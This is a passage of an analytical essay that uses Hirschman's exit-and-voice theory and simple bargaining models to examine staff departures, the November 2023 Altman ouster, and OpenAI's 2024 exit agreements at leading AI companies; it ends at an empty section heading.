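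Hagey and Jin describe years of quarrels over power and credit as well as safety. Amodei's conditions for staying fit that account. He asked to report to the board and to have distance from a colleague, but is not reported to have asked for slower releases or a larger safety budget. Reporting to the board might have given him more control over releases and the safety budget, so his conditions do not show that safety was a pretext. But they make his departure a less clear example of exit over policy than Anthropic's later reputation suggests.

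### Did the most concerned leave first?

Hirschman argued that the most quality-conscious members leave first only if they can find something better elsewhere, usually at a higher price. If the only alternatives are cheaper and worse, they stay longest and complain most.

In 2018, a researcher who thought OpenAI was careless had no obviously more careful company of the same kind to join. So Amodei stayed for about three years after he first thought of quitting, and spent most of that time arguing. He left once enough colleagues were willing to build such a company with him. Several of them had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the new company started with a team that had already built leading models together.

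No one has measured dissent inside OpenAI before and after they left. The company lost two critics who ran important parts of it and had shown that they could block a decision. Anyone who later shared their concerns started without allies of that rank. But dissent didn't disappear. Both the board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023 and the public resignations of 2024 involved people who had stayed or joined later. Unlike the Nigerian railway, which had a fixed set of shippers to lose, a company that keeps hiring people who worry about AI will keep gaining critics.

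### How competition can comfort a poor performer

In chapter 5 of his book, Hirschman argued that a little competition can be worse than none when it removes the critics without doing the managers much harm, as at the Nigerian railway. He also cited the American post office, where customers who most needed speed could telephone or send a telegram, so the post office could go on serving everyone else badly. He thought such an organisation, which he called a lazy monopoly, might even welcome a competitor that took away its most troublesome customers.

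OpenAI fits half of this description. It lost about a dozen people but still released ChatGPT two years later and became one of the most valuable private companies in the world. It is much less clear that the critics would have changed its course if they had stayed. Between 2018 and 2020 they won disputes about who would work on what, but by Amodei's account they never persuaded OpenAI's leaders to share their vision. Those leaders were also pursuing a strategy they believed in, rather than being lazy, so the split benefited them by reducing arguments about it.

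The opposite view is that a rival gives everyone who stays more leverage. Anthropic claimed to handle releases more carefully, which mattered to safety-minded staff. After 2021, an OpenAI researcher who objected to a release could credibly threaten to move there, and OpenAI would lose that researcher to a competitor.

Both effects can operate at once, and which is larger depends on how many objectors leave. Suppose 20 employees object to a policy and have nowhere better to work. Then a suitable rival opens, and managers give each remaining objector twice as much weight because any of them might leave too. If 8 leave, the 12 who stay carry as much weight as 24 did before, so the objectors gain influence. They lose influence if 12 leave, because the remaining 8 carry only as much weight as 16 did before.

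More generally, if the rival multiplies each objector's weight by k, voice gets stronger as long as the share who leave is below 1 − 1/k. That limit is half when k is 2, but only a fifth when k is 1.25. These numbers are invented, and the limit holds only if the people who leave are no more persuasive than those who stay. Hirschman thought the leavers were more persuasive, in which case fewer departures would be enough to weaken the opposition.

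On this reasoning, the critics who stay at a company benefit most from a small rival that many people admire but few can join. Anthropic was like that in its first years. By 2026 it was hiring so fast that it could take a large share of another company's critics.

### Pressure from outside

People who start a competitor can also try to change their old employer by example. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and OpenAI published a comparable framework that December. Anthropic's example may have contributed, but so may the British government's request that leading AI companies set out their safety policies before a summit in November.

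Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot were circulating inside OpenAI shortly before its leaders told staff to launch one, ChatGPT, within weeks. If the rumours influenced the decision, competition from Anthropic made OpenAI hurry, even though Anthropic's founders had left partly because they thought OpenAI was careless.

Some Anthropic employees now think the contest has changed their own company too. Shaya Zarkesh, an engineer who left in 2026, explained why in a letter to former teammates, according to 凤凰网's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026). In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic's staff once debated whether to do any research that makes models more capable. The company then settled on staying close to the most advanced models without speeding up progress, and it now treats self-improving AI as a goal worth pursuing.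 Zarkesh joined only in October 2024, so the account of the earliest debates is probably second-hand.

According to Zarkesh, people who believe their company is better for the world than its rivals come to see winning as a good deed. Proposals that might slow the company down then rarely succeed, and staff have a motive to think as badly as possible of OpenAI. This is a serious problem for the idea that exit can improve an industry. The founders of a rival need to believe that their old company can't be trusted, and that belief makes it harder for the two companies to cooperate later, even if the old one changes.

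### The contest for researchers

In the summer of 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, began recruiting for a new unit called Superintelligence Labs. OODA Loop reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made offers in person to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Pay packages for the most sought-after people reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei refused to match them, arguing that this would be unfair to equally good engineers whom Meta had not approached. He also had a commercial reason, since matching one offer would encourage other employees to seek offers of their own.

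Companies found it easier to attract people with money than to keep them. Several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, lost four of its co-founders within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, reportedly went back to OpenAI. Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer and part of his start-up's team, but he left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, announced he was joining Anthropic.

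Two companies have tried to measure this movement. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to work out how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. Zeki, a British data company, counted hires and departures among 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Beatrice Nolan (2026) published Zeki's results that August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

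| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 in 2025 |

SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse. Zeki found that, of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

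DeepMind is close to Anthropic in one column of the table and far behind it in the other, partly because the ratio of hires to departures also depends on how much a company hires. If two companies with 100 researchers each lose 10 in a year, and one hires 20 people while the other hires 220, their ratios are 2 and 22, although their researchers were equally likely to leave. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022 and DeepMind's by 27%, so much of the gap reflects growth. But growth can't explain all of the fall in DeepMind's ratio, from about 12 in mid-2023 to 2.

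The retention figures have other weaknesses. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that they cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, so everyone in them joined before Meta's recruiting drive began. Anthropic was tiny then, and people who choose a small company with an unusual mission may be especially committed to it. LinkedIn profiles can be wrong or out of date, and they don't separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of the company.

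SignalFire's next annual report (2026) did not update the company-by-company figures. Any new figure for Anthropic would be hard to interpret. The investor Paul Kedrosky put its employees' median tenure at about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If that is right, most of its staff haven't been there long enough to count in a two-year measure.

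If people leave at a steady pace, 80% retention over two years means that about 11% leave each year, and 67% means about 18%. SignalFire's 2026 report puts annual turnover among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%. The comparison is rough, since new recruits generally leave sooner than long-serving staff, but Anthropic's early employees seem to have left about as often as ordinary engineers do, even though rivals wanted them far more. Exit can be very easy without being very common, and Hirschman thought that combination was best for voice.

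### What management learns from a departure

When a researcher leaves for a bigger offer, managers learn that a competitor pays more. When one leaves because of a shortage of computing power, they learn something about how they divide it between teams. They don't learn from either departure whether to sign a military contract or delay a model. They can learn that from a resignation over policy, but only if they know that policy was the stated reason and believe it.

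People rarely leave for just one reason. Beatrice Nolan spoke to three current and two former DeepMind employees, who blamed the departures on cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Others disliked the shift from open-ended research to work on Gemini, or the tighter rules on publishing papers. None is reported to have mentioned military contracts, even though DeepMind's London staff were trying to form a union over those contracts. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms may have attracted some of the researchers who moved there, but they also got valuable shares, and the data on job moves can't separate the two motives.

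Managers can choose whichever of the many possible explanations is easiest to act on. Raising a salary costs money, but it doesn't require anyone to admit that a policy was wrong. What it would have taken to keep someone is a better clue to their motive. A researcher who would have stayed for twice the pay was not leaving over policy, even if they gave that reason in their resignation letter. If they turned down the raise, they probably had a motive other than pay, but it might have been status or dislike of the boss rather than policy.

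A company can lose a critic even when the critic leaves for unrelated reasons. Jeff Dean, who had publicly opposed mass surveillance and had heard Alex Turner's objections to the Pentagon agreement, left Google in August 2026 to start a company with three colleagues. Nothing in the reports connects his departure to military work, but employees who oppose the next military contract will have one less sympathetic listener in senior management.

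The hiring contest may also change who joins AI companies. Amodei has reportedly worried that new recruits come to Anthropic for the money instead of the mission. Such recruits would have little of what Hirschman calls loyalty to keep them there when they disagree with a decision, and perhaps less interest in the decision itself. A company could then have high retention and little internal criticism because its staff were waiting for their shares to vest.

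### Has easy exit replaced voice?

The best evidence that it hasn't comes from OpenAI. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) describes a small group of highly paid researchers who openly challenged their executives. Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some of them had criticised. Employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep top researchers. This is close to the bargaining model's prediction that managers will change a policy because people who are hard to replace might leave.

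An investor's opinion doesn't establish why OpenAI acted, though. The company said its policy positions followed from the growing abilities of its technology. People close to the AI companies also told Curi that executives were responding to a political backlash and trying to shape rules they now saw as inevitable. OpenAI dismissed three employees the day before the article appeared, so being in demand did not protect everyone.

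Google's researchers could leave just as easily as OpenAI's, but Google signed the Pentagon agreement over its employees' objections while departures from DeepMind were rising. OpenAI's concessions involved a donation and positions on state laws, which the company could change without breaking a contract or angering the Pentagon. Easy exit seems to strengthen voice much more when a concession is fairly easy for the company to make.

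Departures may instead be draining companies of their critics, but this is harder to detect because the evidence would be letters that nobody writes. Researchers could test for it by following the employees who signed the 2026 letters under their own names and comparing them with colleagues in similar jobs who did not sign. If the signatories left sooner than those colleagues and subsequent letters at the same company attracted fewer people, that would support Hirschman's fear. If most of the signatories stayed and kept signing while their employers competed to keep them, competition from rivals would more likely be strengthening their voice. About half of the early signatories of the letter to Google and OpenAI withheld their names, so this test would miss many of the people with the most to lose.

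## The threat to leave OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly everyone at the company then threatened to leave together for the same employer. They told the board what would make them stay, whereas managers have to guess at the reasons of researchers who leave one at a time. Within five days of his dismissal, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who dismissed him had agreed to give up their seats.

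### From dismissal to return

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but no duty to make money for investors. Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion without getting a board seat or any formal say in who ran the company (Kahn, 2023, *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*).

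At about noon in California on Friday, November 17, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it gave no examples. The four directors also removed Brockman as chairman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, followed by Jakub Pachocki, who led research, and a few other researchers.

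More of the reasons for Altman's dismissal emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field) reports that Sutskever had given the board a 52-page memo about Altman, and that by some accounts Murati had supplied much of the material. Toner testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had added to the board's own about deceit and resistance to oversight. She also said that Murati showed no interest in telling her team about this. Employees knew that Sutskever had voted for the dismissal, but most probably took sides without knowing that Murati had helped make the case for it.

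GeekWire, a technology news site that examined more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, found that by Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary for Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman's supporters spent the weekend negotiating with the directors, but on Sunday the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive instead. Most employees skipped the video call meant to introduce him, according to *OpenAI Staff Threatens Exodus, Jeopardizing Company's Future* (2023). Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman.

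In a letter that became public on Monday, staff told the directors that they might resign and join the new Microsoft subsidiary unless the whole board stepped down and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500 signatures, and Zahn (2023), in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, reported nearly 600. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). That is 97% of the staff, compared with about 3.5% of Google's for the first letter against Project Maven. Associated Press (2023) could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

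Murati signed first. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The two sides settled late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive and accepted an investigation into his conduct. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the third seat. The staff got what mattered most to them but not everything in the letter, since one of the old directors remained and neither Altman nor Brockman rejoined the board at that point.

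### Why the threat was credible

Microsoft had told the staff that it had jobs for all of them, and it had the money and computing power to continue their work. According to Siegler's *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated that paying employees for their stakes would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. The lower figure is more than $30 million per employee on average, though individual stakes must have varied enormously. Salesforce also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Fortune (2023) reported that Salesforce extended the offer to employees whose visas were at risk, which meant that more of the staff could believably threaten to leave.

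OpenAI's employees could also move as a team. At Microsoft they would have had the same colleagues and managers, so they would have lost much less of what made them productive than people who leave on their own.

Organising was unusually easy. The company was small enough for people to plan in private group chats and video calls. On Saturday night hundreds of employees had posted heart emojis in support of Altman, so everyone could see how many agreed. Senior managers were among the organisers, so few people had reason to fear their own boss. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that she understood a venture capital firm invested in OpenAI had helped to draft the letter.

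If the employees had carried out their threat, the board's four directors could still have appointed a chief executive, but they could not have trained a model or kept ChatGPT running.

Gehlbach's bargaining model shows how these conditions combine. Let x = 0 mean that the board keeps its decision unchanged, and x = 1 that the staff get everything in their letter. Suppose the staff's outside option, qC, is 0.6, the company's fallback, qL, is 0, and the cost of organising, w, is 0.05. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Organised staff then get

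x = (1 + 0.6 − 0)/2 = 0.8,

or 0.75 after the cost of organising. Without organising they get 0.6. The gain from organising is 0.2 and the cost is only 0.05, so they organise.

Changing one number at a time shows roughly what each condition contributed. If Microsoft had made no offer and the outside option had been 0.2, the staff would have won 0.6 instead of 0.8. If the board could have rebuilt part of the company and its fallback had been 0.2, the staff would have won 0.7. If organising had cost 0.25, they would not have organised.

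One of the model's predictions is badly wrong. Its leaders always match the staff's outside option, so the directors should have offered 0.6 before anyone wrote a letter. Instead they hired Shear. They may have underestimated how many people would leave, or they may have thought an empty OpenAI was better than one run by Altman. Murati's messages support the second explanation. When Altman asked her overnight whether it was time to send the staff letter, she replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep him away from artificial general intelligence. The signatories also complained that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

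If the directors did think this way, they could have accepted OpenAI's collapse, and a threat by staff to leave for various other companies might have failed. But the staff were threatening to do the same work under Altman at Microsoft, which already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology and where no nonprofit board could dismiss him. If the directors had refused, they would have lost the company without stopping Altman. This is an inference from their position, but it would explain why they gave way within two days.

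There were also reasons to doubt the threat. The signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", which committed them to nothing. GeekWire reported that Nadella's hiring announcement was more a way to protect Microsoft whatever happened than a definite plan, and he later testified that hiring the staff was not his preferred outcome. Microsoft did not publicly promise to match everyone's pay until Tuesday, when nearly all the employees had already signed. The board gave in, so nobody knows how many would have left.

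The threat probably would have worked with far fewer than 747 signatures. Several of the most important researchers had already resigned, and losing half of the others would have crippled the company. The staff were also close to the position Hirschman thought best for voice, because they could leave but preferred to stay if Altman came back.

### Why people signed

A signature doesn't record a motive, and the employees had several.

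Many admired Altman and thought the company would do worse without him. Others may have had no strong opinion of him but objected to the board's conduct. It had removed the chief executive of a very successful company without warning, refused to explain why, and replaced his successor two days later. The signatories attacked "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and accused the directors of lacking competence, judgement and care for the mission. Nadella, whose company was OpenAI's largest investor, testified that even he never got a specific explanation.

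Employees also had a great deal of money at stake. They were about to sell some of their holdings to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and they had not yet been paid. Shontell thought the deal was "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. Kahn had predicted on Sunday, the day before the letter became public, that the risk to the sale would give employees a reason to leave or at least to threaten to. The sale went ahead after Altman's return.

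Money explains why someone would want to undo the dismissal, but it doesn't predict everyone's behaviour. Sutskever held one of the largest stakes in the company, worth about $4 billion by Lightcap's figures, and he still voted to dismiss Altman a few weeks before the sale. The motive to protect the share sale also can't be separated from other motives, because someone who sincerely believed that Altman was good for the mission would have signed the same letter.

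Some people probably signed because they were afraid not to. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Their managers were signing, the names were easy to check against the staff list, and by Monday night only 23 people had not signed. In most campaigns signing is riskier than not signing, but here that may have reversed during the day, once Altman's return looked likely and few holdouts remained. The first 500 signatures are therefore better evidence of what people wanted than the last 200.

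### Leader, colleagues and mission

Hirschman meant loyalty to an organisation, but much of the loyalty at OpenAI was to particular people. Altman had already gone, so anyone devoted to him had a reason to follow. In the bargaining model, this devotion raised the value of the outside option, which loyalty to OpenAI would have lowered.

Loyalty to colleagues can keep people at a company, but it makes staying pointless if those colleagues leave. Someone who loved their team and had no opinion about the chief executive would still have joined the other 746 at Microsoft, because staying would have left them with about two dozen colleagues and no team. Employees posted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which expresses this loyalty better than support for Altman.

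The directors said they had acted to defend OpenAI's mission, and the signatories said the directors had undermined it. Kahn recounts that OpenAI's founders created it in 2015 because they feared Google would monopolise artificial general intelligence. A threat to take almost the entire staff to Microsoft is hard to reconcile with that purpose. An employee could still have made it in good faith, believing that this group was the world's best chance of building the technology well and that keeping them together mattered more than which company employed them. But that belief leaves out the part of the original plan that gave a nonprofit board the power to overrule the people building the technology.

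For most employees all three loyalties recommended signing, so we can't tell from the letter which was strongest. The loyalties conflicted for Sutskever and Murati, who both seem to have wanted the company to survive more than they wanted Altman out. Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When he reversed himself, he wrote that he loved what they had built together and would do everything he could to "reunite the company", but he did not say that his concerns had been mistaken. Murati testified that she stood by her criticisms of Altman's management. On the Monday she urged Nadella to publicly state his support for the whole team, so that researchers would not leave for "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind and Musk.

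Other employees may have made the same choice with less information, so the 747 signatures were not necessarily all endorsements of how Altman ran the company.

### Whether the settlement weakened oversight

The directors' one serious power over the chief executive was to dismiss him, and most of them lost their seats after they used it. Any later director who considers dismissing a popular chief executive at OpenAI has to expect the staff to follow him, and a chief executive who knows this has less reason to fear the board.

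Altman and Microsoft also influenced who replaced the directors. Altman proposed the three members of the new board and asked Microsoft's executives whether the choices were acceptable. GeekWire reported that Nadella had objected to two other candidates because of their ties to competitors. One was Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business during the Maven dispute. Nadella testified that Altman had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. A lawyer for Musk asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety, and Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem.

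The day after the settlement, Fortune (2023) concluded that financial interests had prevailed and that OpenAI would move further from its safety-first origins. In March 2024 the investigation found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI never released a written report.

Employees had also been able to take complaints about the chief executive to the old board. Sutskever and Murati had done this, which is what Hirschman meant by appealing over a manager's head. The staff's use of collective voice in November made individual voice harder, because anyone considering a similar complaint now knew that directors who acted on it might lose their seats and that colleagues might side with the chief executive.

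Those who think the staff saved OpenAI have a good argument too. If the directors had held out, most of the researchers might have gone to Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over them. The settlement kept the nonprofit in control of the company. Altman had to accept an investigation and spent about four months without a board seat, and D'Angelo gave the new board some continuity with the old one. Taylor (2023) listed the new board's priorities as stabilising the company, recruiting more qualified directors and improving governance. The old directors had also handled the dismissal poorly. They told Microsoft only minutes beforehand and never gave the staff enough evidence to judge whether the decision was right. They barely tried to persuade the staff, although directors who expect to overrule a popular chief executive need to persuade at least some of his employees.

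The two arguments rest on different comparisons. The settlement left the board with more authority than it would have had over an empty company, but with less practical power than it had on November 16. The staff's own threat to leave largely created the danger of an empty company, so crediting them with averting it is generous. On balance the episode weakened oversight, in good part because of the directors' mistakes.

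### Whether it proved the power of employees

People often cite the November 2023 threat to leave OpenAI as proof of how powerful AI researchers are. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, lists it alongside calls for whistleblower protection and protests against military contracts. It attributes the researchers' power to their scarcity, and repeats one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world once knew how to build a state-of-the-art model.

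The staff had leverage, but so did Microsoft, which could already have cut off OpenAI's money and computing power over the weekend. Kahn considered this the strongest leverage anyone had. The directors reportedly came close to resigning on Saturday, before the staff letter, but on Sunday they refused to bring Altman back and hired Shear. They gave in only after nearly the whole company had threatened to leave. Microsoft's pressure alone had not been enough, but the staff's threat would have been much weaker without Microsoft's job offers.

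But the staff were on the same side as their chief executive, most of their senior managers, the largest investor and the venture capital firms. Altman discussed with Murati when to send the employees' letter. Once Sutskever had changed sides, the staff faced three outside directors who held no stake in the company and whose job was to resist commercial pressure if the mission required it. The bargaining model counts the directors as the leaders because they made the decision, but in ordinary language the employees were supporting management against the board that supervised it.

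The employees' threat would have been less credible if they had opposed Altman, for example by objecting to a product launch that he and Microsoft both wanted. Microsoft would not have offered to hire them all. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella testified that he had wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or working for a rival. Employees who quit over the launch would have had to find jobs separately or persuade someone to fund a company for them. No executive would have signed first, and investors would have had no reason to help draft the letter. The company could also have survived, because some staff would have stayed.

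To use invented numbers again, the outside option might be 0.5, since these researchers would still be in demand. The company's fallback might be 0.3 and the cost of organising 0.2. Organising would gain them only 0.1, less than it would cost, so they would not organise. The people and their skills are the same as in the first example.

The episode may still have given the staff leverage over management, because it showed them how quickly they could organise and showed Altman how much his position depended on them. A chief executive who owes his job to his employees may take more care not to anger them. But to use that leverage, the staff would have to agree as widely as they had in November, and a dispute over safety or a military contract was much more likely to divide them than the sudden loss of a popular boss and a share sale.

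## OpenAI's exit agreements and the public resignations of 2024

In May 2024, six months after OpenAI's staff brought Sam Altman back, the two leaders of its main safety team resigned. Nearly the whole company had signed a letter threatening to leave over Altman, but no comparable letter followed these resignations. Reporters who asked why the two had left found that former employees would not talk, and soon learned that OpenAI let former employees keep their shares only if they stayed silent.

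### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI's employees often earned more from equity, meaning a stake in the company, than from their salaries. Equity vests over several years, and people in the technology industry generally regard vested equity as theirs, like wages already paid. On May 17 Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that OpenAI treated it differently when people left. The company sent them exit papers that worked like this:

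1. To keep their vested equity, employees had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days.
2. The papers also banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives (a non-disparagement term) and from disclosing confidential information.
3. The agreement was itself secret, so even admitting that it existed broke it.
4. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

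Companies that want a promise like this usually pay extra severance for it, but OpenAI offered only to let departing employees keep what they had already earned.

A second article, published by Vox on May 22, used leaked documents to show how OpenAI applied the terms. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. OpenAI refused one employee's request for another week to find a lawyer, and told another that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. When one employee hired a lawyer and held out, OpenAI threatened to bar him from ever taking part in a tender offer. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so these occasional company-run sales were the main way to turn equity into money. OpenAI could make people's shares almost worthless by excluding them from the sales, and still say truthfully that it had never taken any shares away.

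The documents that set up OpenAI's equity holding company gave OpenAI more ways to pressure people. OpenAI could choose who was allowed to sell in a tender offer and could reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

The threat might not have held up in court, as one commenter argued in a forum discussion that simeon_c started about the agreements. But it could still work, because someone with a week to decide, no lawyer and most of their savings at stake is unlikely to challenge it.

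### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance. He resigned in the spring of 2024, writing that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, and he refused to sign the exit agreement. TIME valued the equity at stake at about $2 million. In the forum discussion, Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. By those figures, the family would have had roughly $350,000 without the shares.

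He was prepared to give up about $2 million to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI, though he wrote that he wasn't sure what he would want to say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. Even so, he was not completely free to talk, because he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he was hired.

OpenAI backed down in stages after Piper's first article. On May 18 Altman said the company had never taken back vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision, said he had not known about it, and invited worried former employees to contact him. On May 22 he and two other executives answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

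The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo no longer stood to lose his. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was also releasing most of them from the ban on criticism and removing the ban from its standard exit papers. The release did not cover people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Those who had negotiated such a promise were probably fairly senior, so the exception may have covered some of the people with the most to disclose. OpenAI also did not firmly commit to letting every former employee sell in future tender offers. A spokesperson said only that the company had let them sell in the past and did not expect that to change.

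This is one of the best-documented cases of employees changing an AI company's conduct. The demand was specific, and OpenAI met most of it within six days of the first article. OpenAI gave the article less credit for the change. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But that was around the time Kokotajlo left, so his refusal may have drawn their attention to it. Altman's first apology also offered help only to those who asked, and OpenAI issued the general release after five more days of criticism.

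Altman's claim that he had not known is harder to accept because he had signed the holding company's documents in April 2023, though he may not have read them closely.

### A penalty on speaking more than on leaving

Hirschman argued that a heavy penalty for leaving discourages people from even threatening to leave. OpenAI's agreements only partly fit this argument. They were already in use in November 2023, when 97% of the staff threatened to resign together. Microsoft's offer of jobs may have protected those employees from much of the loss, and many of them had probably never heard of the terms. But the penalty was also unusual because employees who left could avoid it by signing and keeping quiet.

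Suppose an engineer has vested shares worth V and values being free to criticise the company at s. Without the agreement, the engineer can leave and keep both, but under it they must give up whichever they value less. The agreement therefore lowers their outside option by the smaller of s and V. This loss is zero for someone with no criticism to make. For most of those who wanted to speak but signed, it was the value of speaking. Kokotajlo valued speaking more than his shares, so he expected to lose their full value.

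The company gains too, because a resignation does less damage if nobody explains it. In Gehlbach's bargaining model, this raises the company's fallback, qL. If the agreement lowers the staff's outside option, qC, from 0.4 to 0.3 and raises qL from 0.1 to 0.2, the payoff to organised staff falls from (1 + 0.4 − 0.1)/2 = 0.65 to (1 + 0.3 − 0.2)/2 = 0.55. Their gain from organising is half the surplus, which stays at 0.25, so they have as much reason to organise as before. An ordinary exit penalty lowers only qC, which makes staff more likely to organise, whereas a penalty on criticism can reduce their payoff without giving them the same added reason to organise.

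That calculation assumes staff know about the agreement. A gang that wants to prevent desertion has to let its members know what happens to deserters. OpenAI's terms could silence former employees even if no current employee had heard of them, so keeping the terms secret made sense. The secrecy is a reason to think the agreements did little to suppress the threat of exit before May 2024 but a great deal to suppress voice from outside.

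The exit agreements also kept the remaining staff from finding out how many others were unhappy, which East Germans had been able to do in 1989. Some participants in the forum discussion thought a secret promise of this kind should disqualify a person from jobs where others might take their silence about a company as approval.

### The end of the superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then supported his return, led OpenAI's superalignment team with Jan Leike. The team studied how to keep control of AI systems much more intelligent than humans.

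Sutskever wrote when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", but a few days later he added that the company's safety culture had taken second place to its products. OpenAI had not yet released anyone from the ban on criticism, so either he had not accepted the ban or he was willing to risk breaking it. While the agreements were in force, outsiders could not tell whether Sutskever's farewell was sincere.

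William Saunders, who had worked on the same team, resigned that February and answered "no comment" when asked why. By April 2025 he had joined other former employees in accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. This is consistent with the agreements having kept critics quiet, but he may also have changed his mind.

Part of the dispute was over computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. A member of the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often refused the team's requests, blocking its work, according to the compilation *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*. Fortune later reported that the team never received its 20%. OpenAI could have made up the difference later, but it dissolved the team after ten months and said that it was moving the work into its other research groups.

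If these reports are right, the team's leaders could not get resources that the company had publicly promised them. Both were in great demand elsewhere, and Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. Computing power used for safety research could not be used for products, and OpenAI seems to have wanted it for products more than it wanted to keep Leike. In Clark, Golder and Golder's model, even a credible threat to leave fails when the company values what it would have to give up more than it values keeping the employee.

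*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024. He was hardly a neutral source, and people disagree about who belongs in that group. In October, Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised the company on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. As at the Nigerian railway, the people who cared most about the problem left first. Their departures brought no known increase in computing power for safety research, and left fewer people inside the company to ask for it.

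### The "Right to Warn" letter

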